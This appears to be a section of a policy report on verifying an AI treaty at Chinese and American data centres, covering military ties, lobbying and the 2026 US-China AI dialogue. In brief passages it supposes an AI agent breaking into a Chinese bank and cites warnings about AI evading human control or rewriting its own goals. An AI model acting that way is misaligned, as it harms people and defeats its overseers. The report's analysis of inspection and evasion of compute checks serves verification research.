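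The US Department of Defense's stated grounds for listing Alibaba and Baidu, the companies that matter most here, as Chinese military companies are thin. Its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the same two reasons for both. They are "indirectly affiliated" with the agency that holds the state's shares in companies, and they are affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry oversees defence research universities, but it also regulates ordinary telecoms and cloud businesses. The notice alleges a tie to the army itself for some other companies, such as the server maker Sugon, but not for Alibaba or Baidu. However, the department publishes only the unclassified part of the list.

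China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are on the list because the state owns or controls them, but DeepSeek is not on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's separate trade blacklist, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Diplomacy therefore affects which companies the US government lists.

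Courts have begun to question the Pentagon's evidence for its list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026 an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support one of the grounds for listing it. WuXi AppTec, a contract research company, won an injunction the same month, and the Pentagon removed it from the list in November (Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026)). On 26 October Alibaba won a narrower injunction, which stopped the government from denying contracts to companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba (Baptista and Chen's *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026)). Alibaba stays on the list while its main case continues.

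A treaty body could not use this list to decide which data centres contain military secrets. The list's legal test concerns a company's ties to the state, so it would cover a China Telecom building that only stores films and would miss an unlisted company with a navy contract.

### State-owned computing and the national network

No public register lists who owns China's AI chips, but the telecoms groups publish their own totals. In mid-2025 China Telecom reported 43 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) of AI computing, China Mobile 33 and China Unicom 30. The industry ministry put the national total at 788 exaflops, so the three groups owned about 13 percent. China Telecom and China Mobile can also sell capacity that belongs to partners, and counting it raises the three groups' share to about 21 percent.

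These figures are rough because companies may count calculations at different levels of precision. They also leave out computing centres owned by local governments, state universities and other state-owned companies. The state may well own a quarter or a third of the computing in China, but that is a guess.

Private companies probably have most of China's best AI chips. Beijing approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in 2026, and more than 400,000 of the chips could reach leading Chinese AI firms, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee. The committee also cited reports that Alibaba trains its Qwen models in Southeast Asia and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Inspectors who visited only sites in China would miss these clusters. But they might be the easiest to open to inspectors,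 since the Chinese military is unlikely to run secret work in a Malaysian data center.

Ownership matters less if the state can move computing work between data centers. Under its "East Data, West Compute" policy, China is building eight computing hubs, four near its big cities and four in regions with plenty of clean energy. Under a 2023 directive, the hubs should receive 60 percent of new computing capacity. They are part of a planned national network that would let customers buy computing when they need it. A customer in Shanghai would submit a job, scheduling software would find spare chips in Guizhou or Inner Mongolia, and the customer would pay for the time used.

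A network that schedules computing jobs across many data centres could send a police or defence contractor's job to a data centre that otherwise serves shops and banks. The data centre's operator might not know who the customer was, because the scheduling company would hold that record. Inspectors would need the scheduler's logs as well as the data centre's. But a central scheduler could make inspection easier if it kept one reliable record of work at many sites, and if Beijing ordered it to send military jobs elsewhere.

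Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) is the broadest attempt to measure the military ties of Chinese AI data centres. It identified 207 Chinese-owned sites, about half of them operating and the rest announced. Of the 856 organisations involved in the build-out, 88, or about 10 percent, had ties to the military, the defence industry or a body under American sanctions. That definition is very broad, since Huawei is under sanctions, and a data centre is not military just because one of its suppliers has a defence customer. Strider also sells this kind of intelligence to clients. Even so, the finding suggests that many sites have no documented military tie, so China could probably offer inspectors a substantial list of civilian ones.

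### American companies' military work

American cloud companies would fail a test based on military ties more clearly than Alibaba would. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering unclassified, secret and top secret work. Amazon has run a cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014. In November 2025 it promised to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, including nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity.

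American AI developers also work for the military. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together they could receive $800 million, more than the $535.5 million total for the Chinese contracts whose value McFaul and colleagues could determine. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the American one is a ceiling and the Chinese one omits secret contracts. The American developers signed with the military directly and in public, while most of the evidence about DeepSeek concerns other companies that build on its models.

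The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* notes that some Chinese military approaches mirror American ones, such as the Pentagon's Replicator programme for cheap drones.

American companies have sometimes refused military work. Google let a contract for analysing drone footage lapse after its employees protested in 2018. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI meanwhile agreed to supply models for classified networks. No large Chinese AI company has publicly refused to work for China's armed forces, although a company that refused privately would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

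In both the United States and China, the most secret work should already run on separate machines. The Pentagon requires secret cloud systems to run on dedicated equipment with cleared staff, apart from commercial customers. China forbids connecting computers that hold state secrets to public networks. Sensitive but unclassified work, such as a defence contractor's engineering simulations or a logistics plan for an army base, is harder to separate.

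Civilian and military computers can be separate machines and still share a campus, a gate and a power supply. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres. One was Savannah River in South Carolina, where the government processes tritium for nuclear weapons. The Air Force offered companies land on five of its bases. A commercial data centre on one of these sites might do no military work, but a Chinese inspector would have to enter a military or nuclear site to reach it.

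### A mixed cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese telecoms operator has a campus in Inner Mongolia with 20,000 AI chips in four equal halls. Three halls serve private companies, and the fourth serves an institute that designs sonar for the navy. Suppose also that a treaty bans undeclared training runs of more than 3 million chip-hours, slightly more than the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in 2024. The fourth hall's 5,000 chips could reach that limit in 25 days.

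China could exclude the whole campus from inspection on security grounds. This would protect the navy's work, but the operator could then use all 20,000 chips for a forbidden run and finish it in just over six days. One small navy contract would be enough to close a large site to inspectors, as with the American exclusion for national security.

Under managed access, inspectors would enter every hall, count the chips and read the civilian logs. In the fourth hall, which runs the navy's jobs, escorts would cover the customers' names and the purpose of each job but leave its size visible. If the largest job used 400 chips for 50 hours, it took 20,000 chip-hours, far below the limit, and inspectors would not need to know that it concerned sonar. However, the operator could split a forbidden run into 150 log entries of that size. Inspectors could catch this by re-running some of the jobs, but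 the navy would not allow that.

A physical partition would give the fourth hall its own entrance, network and power supply. Inspectors would check the other 15,000 chips as they would at any civilian site and confirm that no data cable crossed the wall. They could also read the power meter outside. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, 5,000 chips draw 7.5 megawatts, and a reading of 12 megawatts would suggest the hall held 8,000. Inspectors would not see a forbidden run inside the hall, but the treaty could limit such runs by capping the size of sealed halls. With 500 chips, the same run would take 250 days.

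Metering would put a device on the chips or their network cables to record how much they compute and communicate, but not the data itself. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions needs only small groups of chips. The meter could reveal a large run without revealing its subject, but it might miss one that engineers had designed to look like many small jobs. Some training is also hard to tell from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the time producing answers and learns from their scores. The navy would also have to trust a device that foreigners had helped design.

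| Method | Chip-hours that could go unchecked in 30 days | Violation it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of the site | 14.4 million | Any forbidden run on the campus |
| Managed access | 3.6 million, if the logs are false | A large run recorded as many small jobs |
| Physical partition | 3.6 million, or 360,000 with a 500-chip cap | A forbidden run inside the sealed hall |
| Metering | None, if every chip has a working meter | Training disguised as ordinary use |

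A partition with a cap looks like the most practical choice at present. It needs no new technology, and both countries already keep classified systems on separate networks. Its main drawback would be that the operator could no longer lend the navy's idle chips to a civilian customer. A cap of 500 chips would also force the institute to move most of its work to a site outside the inspection system. The treaty would then need some limit on the total computing at such sites, or the uninspected computing would just move from a sealed hall to a sealed campus.

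### A difference of degree

The same four methods would apply to an Amazon campus in Virginia, with the same weaknesses. The Chinese and American militaries both buy commercial AI, rely on companies that also serve civilians, and have secrets that would justify closing a building to inspectors. On the public evidence, the largest American cloud companies have more direct military business than Alibaba or Baidu. Military-civil fusion is therefore a poor reason to assume that Chinese companies could not open civilian sites to inspection if American companies could.

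The Chinese state has more control than the US government over the boundary between civilian and military computing. It owns a sizeable share of the computing, can direct the network that moves jobs between sites, and faces little public resistance from companies. It could use that power to move military work out of a building before an inspection, which would make honest separation quicker than in the United States, but it could also move the work back the day after inspectors left. American officials could make similar changes through contracts, but more people would know about them, including shareholders, journalists and members of Congress.

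The difference is large but still one of degree, and it affects how often inspectors should return more than whether they could enter. At the Inner Mongolia campus, an operator that reconnected the sealed hall could complete a forbidden run on all 20,000 chips in just over six days. An annual visit would probably miss it, so the treaty would need seals on the cables or a permanent power meter.

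## How far Chinese technology companies influence the rules they live under

In 2015 China's transport ministry published draft rules for ride-hailing apps that would have required permits for companies, cars and drivers, and let cities limit the number of cars. Didi, the largest ride-hailing company, objected. One of its executives, Liu Qing, submitted a proposal to a national advisory body through the official federation of private businesses, where her father had been a deputy chairman. *From 'State Control' to 'Business Lobbying'* (Huang and Chen, 2017) reports that Didi then bypassed the ministry and argued its case to policy advisers in the State Council, China's cabinet. The final rules dropped the limits on prices and car numbers, much as Liu had asked. But Beijing and Shanghai soon restricted the work to registered local residents.

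So Chinese companies do lobby, and sometimes they get what they want. If they can change a domestic rule, they might also be able to weaken or encourage an inspection agreement.

### Channels of influence

Regulators consult companies partly because they lack expertise. The Cyberspace Administration has written most of China's AI rules, but *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that the agency relies heavily on outsiders for technical and legal detail. It may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft passages. It circulates the text among its own bureaus and other ministries, publishes it for comment, and then sends the revised version back to the ministries.

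Standards committees turn vague rules into tests, and engineers from the large companies sit on their working groups. In October 2023 one of these committees proposed that more than 90 percent of a model's answers to politically sensitive prompts should be acceptable.

Executives also hold seats in the national legislature and in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the advisory body that Didi used. Yang (2019) reported that Baidu founder Robin Li and Tencent founder Pony Ma raised AI and data privacy at that year's annual sessions. In April 2024 the conference held a meeting on the use of AI in industry, according to Trivium China's *Industry gets invited to AI policymaking* (2024). A few founders get to speak to the top leadership. Xi Jinping met a group in February 2025 that included Jack Ma of Alibaba and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek.

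Local officials need companies for taxes and jobs, and a large company can threaten to move to another city. Wang and Duckett (2024), in *Local lobbying in single-party authoritarian systems*, used documents and fieldwork to study local business associations, which hire retired officials and seek seats on advisory bodies.

The state also uses some of these channels to instruct companies. Government sponsors set up and supervise many industry alliances, and CSET found that companies had to take part in Hangzhou's alliance to qualify for some of the city's research subsidies.

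### What research on Chinese lobbying finds

*The Business of Lobbying in China* (Kennedy 2009) drew on more than 300 interviews to compare lobbying in the steel, consumer electronics and software industries. It found that companies influenced national policy on taxes, technical standards and intellectual property, though how they lobbied varied by industry. But this research was done before Xi Jinping took power and tightened the Party's control over business.

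Huang and Chen examined 293 proposals that the business federation and its trade chambers submitted to the advisory conference, and interviewed federation staff. About 31 percent of the proposals asked for financial support and 21.5 percent for regulatory changes. Requests for lower taxes were also common. Eighty-two proposals questioned existing laws or policies.

Proposals had the most influence if they fitted the Party's general policy or came from entrepreneurs with political rank. One federation employee recalled that a government department had listed its seven central tasks and would not consider anything unrelated to them. The federation has also screened out proposals that clashed with the Party line, so the sample lacks those that would best test whether companies can change the leadership's mind.

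Companies also try to influence how an issue is framed before officials draft rules. In early 2020, regulators were preparing to act against "deepfakes". That May, Tencent's research institute published a report calling the word unscientific and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. Sheehan found that the term had never appeared in state media before the report. The Cyberspace Administration used it in the title of its draft rules in January 2022, though how it reached the drafters is unknown. The rules covered AI-generated text and images as well as face-swapping videos, so Tencent's report may have contributed to wider regulation than the company wanted.

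Sheehan had better evidence of what led to a rule that went against the companies. In 2020 a magazine article described food-delivery drivers who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. Advisers who helped draft the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms told Sheehan that the article and the public anger it caused had led to the clauses protecting such workers. There is no comparable testimony about Tencent's report.

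### The generative AI rules of 2023

The best-documented case of possible company influence concerns China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 11 April and issued the final rules with six other agencies in July. The table compares the main clauses of the two versions, using the English translations in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

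| Subject | April draft | July rules | Change for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Public services only | Looser |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Looser |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take measures to make it more accurate and reliable | Looser |
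| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, retrain the model and report to the authorities | No deadline, but a new duty to report |
| User profiling | Banned | No ban | Looser |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Looser |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination | Warnings and suspension | Looser |
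| Official inspection | Describe data, algorithms and systems on request | Explain data and algorithms, and give inspectors technical and data support | Tighter |

The change to the training data clause mattered most. Developers train large models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and no company could guarantee that all of it was true. The fines mattered far less, since 100,000 yuan is only about $14,000.

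The inspection clause is the most relevant to an AI treaty, and its final text did not lighten companies' duty. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, read the final text as requiring companies to hand over actual training data and algorithms, where the draft had required only descriptions. The translation is less definite, because it requires companies to explain their data and provide "necessary" support. On either reading, Chinese developers already have to open their work to Chinese inspectors. In return, inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential, a protection companies would probably want from a treaty body too.

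### Why the draft changed

Sun and Zeng write that several changes to the draft appear to reflect comments from legal experts and from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones. Baidu had an obvious interest because it had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie chatbot a month before the draft. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* also reports that some influential technology companies have succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage.

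But Beijing had its own reasons to relax the rules. China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment was above 20 percent by the middle of 2023, and ChatGPT had shown the country's leaders that Chinese developers were behind. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, was listed second among the seven agencies that signed the rules, which suggests that growth had become a higher priority. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules served to help the industry and offered the public little protection. On this view, officials would have wanted softer rules even if no company had lobbied for them.

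The timing does not show whether the comments led to the revisions. The comment period closed on 10 May, and the Cyberspace Administration approved the final version internally on 23 May. Thirteen days is enough to rewrite some clauses, but officials may also have started revising before the comments arrived.

Outsiders can establish that a company asked for a change and that the change followed, but usually not that officials would have refused it if the company hadn't asked. For that they would need the successive drafts with each agency's comments, or frank accounts from the people who wrote them. A company's success against a ministry is also weaker evidence of its influence if another part of the government was on its side. When Didi lobbied in 2016, for example, the State Council, China's cabinet, was promoting "mass innovation and entrepreneurship", so Didi was asking for something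 the cabinet already favoured.

The softer text also gave companies less freedom than its wording suggested. Developers had to file details of their algorithms in a government registry, and Sheehan found that regulators began to treat this filing as a licence, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's answers. Officials could therefore hold up any product, but the system did not stop the industry from growing. The Cyberspace Administration accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

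### The shelved AI law

The State Council planned to send a general AI law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, then left it out of its plan for 2025. Meanwhile, legal scholars circulated their own drafts. One of these, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, specified when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, but would have let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

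DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* confirmed in January 2026 that China still had no comprehensive AI law. Regulators have kept issuing narrow rules instead. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies regulated companion chatbots, according to a University of Cologne blog.

Singer and Sheehan connect the delay in passing a general law to the same push for development that softened the 2023 rules. There is no public evidence that companies stopped the law. They may not even have gained from the delay, because the law could have limited officials' discretion as well as adding duties. The delay is weaker evidence of corporate influence than the 2023 rules, for which the companies' requests can be compared with the revised clauses.

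### When Beijing overrode the companies

On 3 November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise about $34 billion, which would have made it the world's largest listing. Jack Ma had criticised financial regulators in a speech ten days earlier, and many observers thought the speech prompted the halt. Regulators also had reason to worry about Ant's lending, because it arranged a huge volume of consumer loans and left nearly all the risk with banks. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices.

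Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021, although officials had reportedly urged it to postpone the listing because of concerns about its data. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration announced an investigation, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022 it fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Didi had escaped limits on prices and car numbers in 2016, but it could not protect a listing that officials thought might expose data to foreigners. An AI inspection would raise the same fear. The 2016 and 2021 cases are not directly comparable, however, because Beijing had become much stricter with all large technology companies by 2021.

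The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises the law professor Angela Zhang's view that Chinese regulators tend to relax, tighten suddenly and then relax again. If she is right, companies' influence in 2023 may have been partly due to timing, and their response to inspection could depend on the year it was proposed.

Alibaba and ByteDance needed more computing power in 2025, but neither openly defied Beijing's order to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Their shortage probably influenced Beijing's decision to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, though Beijing also wanted Chinese AI to keep up with American AI.

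The controls on staff would affect inspectors directly. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports because they knew things that the government could classify as state secrets. Officials in Zhejiang province screened investors before they met the company's managers and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Beijing also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A treaty inspector who asked to interview DeepSeek's engineers would be seeking access to people whose knowledge Beijing tries to keep in the country. DeepSeek was still entirely privately funded at the time of these restrictions, so they did not depend on state ownership.

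Beijing has also blocked the sale of an AI company that had already left China. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The deal would have made its founders and investors a lot of money, but Beijing forced them to abandon it.

These cases may make the state seem to override companies more often than it does, because a cancelled listing is widely reported, while a measure that officials quietly drop after a company complains leaves almost no public record. Still, they show that even China's richest companies could not stop the leadership from acting when it saw a threat to financial stability, data or strategic technology.

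### Who would decide on foreign inspection

Most known lobbying successes involve agencies that regulate business, but a treaty inspection would also involve other agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how Beijing divides authority over AI. The last column of the table is an inference from each body's duties.

| Body | Main responsibility in AI | Likely concern about inspection |
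|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | International talks | Reaching an agreement that treats China as an equal |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and trade | Technology leaving China |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Disruption to companies |
| NDRC | Economic planning and computing infrastructure | Effects on growth and chip supply |
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithms and data | Data leaving China |
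| Science ministry | Research funding | Loss of research secrets |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security | Exposure of weaknesses in networks |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence | Spies among the inspectors |
| Armed forces | Military use | Exposure of military work |

China's foreign ministry would probably lead the talks, but it cannot give orders to most of the other Chinese bodies involved. At the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical specialists, while China sent mainly diplomats. Singer and Sheehan report that the two sides had different priorities and the talks stalled.

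Responsibility is also divided among the top leaders. Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role in the Party commissions for national security and cyberspace. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy, He Lifeng handles trade talks with the United States, and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. Asia Society considers this division deliberate because agencies with overlapping duties keep one another in check. Nobody below Xi could easily settle a dispute over inspections between trade officials and the security services.

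A company that wanted inspection could seek allies in the industry ministry or the NDRC, especially if the agreement came with access to foreign chips. One that opposed it might only need to warn the security services about what inspectors could learn. Any one of several agencies could probably delay a visit, so a company should find it easier to help block inspection than to secure it. This is speculative. None of the lobbying studies describes a company changing a decision of the security services or the armed forces, but such contacts would be secret.

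### American companies' influence

American authority over AI is divided too. According to Asia Society, the US government's main centre for testing advanced models works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others and has no power over model releases. The National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the White House's cyber office all want a role.

American companies have more ways to use those divisions. They can fund election campaigns, lobby Congress openly and sue. In 2025 technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a campaign group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Opponents of an AI treaty would need only 34 senators to block it. In China, Alibaba cannot fund a rival candidate or win over a blocking minority in the legislature.

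Money does not guarantee success, however. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws that several large technology companies had supported. The US government can also override a company at short notice, as it did in June 2026 when export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market. But American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can fight such decisions in public and keep fighting after the government has made them.

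### What the state needs from the companies

Many foreign observers treat Chinese companies as instruments of the state. The Ant, Didi and Manus cases support this view, as does the Party's presence inside companies. If this view is right, asking whether Alibaba would accept inspection is much the same as asking whether Beijing would.

Companies also understand their technology better than officials do. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites, ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain its algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration because the officials understood so little of the technical detail. Regulators have learned a good deal since then, but they would still rely on engineers at Alibaba or Huawei to judge what an inspection would expose. As in the bargaining model, a company could use that reliance to exaggerate the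 risks.

Each view is probably right about a different kind of decision. The leadership would decide whether to let inspectors into China, and companies would have little power to reverse that choice. They would have more influence over the practical rules, such as the notice period, the definition of a large training run and which files staff may hide from inspectors. In 2023, companies also seem to have had the most effect on technical requirements that officials could relax without giving up control.

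Companies can also resist the state passively. The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, has tried to compile an inventory of the data companies hold. Asia Society reports that companies resisted because the data is commercially valuable. A treaty declaration of chips and training runs would depend on similar reporting by companies. If they understated their figures to the government, China's leaders could unknowingly send inspectors a false declaration.

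## What officials, experts and companies say about inspecting AI

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials said a lot about American proposals to slow AI down but almost nothing about foreign inspectors. American officials were also clearer about which limits they would refuse than about what they would let others check. Such statements are easy to make, so they are better evidence of declared positions than of what the speakers would do.

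### Beijing's reply to the slowdown proposals

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. In the same essay, he asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down.

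Two Chinese ministries had replied to the essay by Anthropic's CEO by 14 September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (The New Indian Express, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

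State media quoted researchers who gave more detailed reasons. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argued that American companies wanted a slowdown because they were finding it harder to stay ahead. State newspapers tend to choose experts who agree with the government, so these interviews are better evidence of Beijing's position than of Chinese expert opinion.

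The complaint about the American lead has some merit because even an equal slowdown could prolong that lead. Suppose the best American model scores 3 points higher than the best Chinese one, and American scores rise by 10 points a year while Chinese scores rise by 12. China would catch up in a year and a half, or in three years if both countries halved their pace. A 3-point gap is realistic, since Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

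One of these objections supports inspection, though none of them is about it. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants its rivals to slow down while it keeps going. A Chinese official who believed this should want inspectors inside Anthropic before agreeing to any limit. Beijing has no way to check, for example, Amodei's disclosure at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

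Beijing also takes some of the risks seriously. China's minister of state security wrote in September that AI posed six main risks, including a threat to the political system (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In November an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, but that the article did not call for a slowdown.

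A security ministry worried about AI could want more checks on companies without wanting foreigners to carry them out. These warnings therefore make it more likely that Beijing will itself inspect Alibaba, but they are weak evidence that it would let anyone else do so.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

According to Asia Society, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington at first issued no similar statement. The two countries held their first exchange in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

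Xi visited the United States later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, to hold the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) noted that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

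Trade officials have led the first exchanges, although the foreign ministry would usually handle a treaty. This could help a deal to exchange chip access for inspection, because the officials who handle chip sales are already involved. But China's security services, which would have to tolerate the inspectors, have no visible role in the talks.

Accounts of the US-China AI talks in November are incomplete. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the contacts technical and said there was nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, the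 governments had still not given a date for the next round or said who would staff the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither of Bessent's topics.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 19 November Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs noted that China's account of the meeting was short and added little. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, according to a *South China Morning Post* report summarised in Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject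 Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the planned November round took place.

The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement included a way to verify compliance, and it is hard to see how a visiting inspector could check it.

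Neither government has mentioned inspection in its public descriptions of the dialogue. The incident channel also differs from an inspection because each government decides what to report. If an AI agent running in a Virginia data centre broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could describe the incident through the channel, but Beijing would have no right to see the job logs. If Washington sent no alert, Beijing would have to base any accusation on its own intelligence, as the Americans did over the *Yinhe*.

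The channel could still help prepare for inspection. To use it, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident and which records a company must keep, and inspectors would need the same definitions. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

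### What American officials have ruled out

The US government has also refused to slow down. Trump played down Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would end the US advantage over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi presents these statements as proof that Washington and its AI companies both want to contain China, but the statements also show that the two governments rejected the same proposal in September.

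Some American statements come closer to ruling out inspection itself. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that talks with other countries must not drift towards "global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". That description would probably cover an international inspectorate with rights of entry, but it might not cover a purely bilateral arrangement, such as the one in the proposal for whole-lab inspection.

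Xi, by contrast, has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. On public statements alone, China looks more open to an inspectorate than the United States does. But China risks little by supporting an international role while the United States opposes one, as with its support for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Xi's proposal would be better evidence of China's willingness to be inspected if the United States accepted it and the two countries had to discuss which buildings to open.

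American experts have mostly recommended starting much smaller. At a Brookings Institution event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for now. According to China Daily, his reasons were that the countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) had proposed in July that the two countries share ways of testing whether a model can help discover new pathogens or evade human control.

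These exchanges would require no site visits and would reveal little about how Chinese companies feel about inspectors, since a company can describe its testing methods without sharing its logs. But Chan thought an official dialogue was needed because people on the Chinese side need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

Amodei and Altman each published another essay on 30 November. Two days later, Chinese advisers responded to the slowdown proposals at a forum in Hong Kong organised by Tsinghua University and two other universities. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to Kanchwala's summary of a *South China Morning Post* report. But Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design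 limits or rewrite their own goals.

Enforcing Gao's rule would require finding out which models could rewrite their own goals. Counting chips would not reveal this, so the rule would need tests of the models themselves and perhaps access to training records. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the panel, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. If so, a company's own declaration would not be enough. Neither adviser is reported to have proposed foreign inspectors, but both described a problem that is hard to solve without some outside checks.

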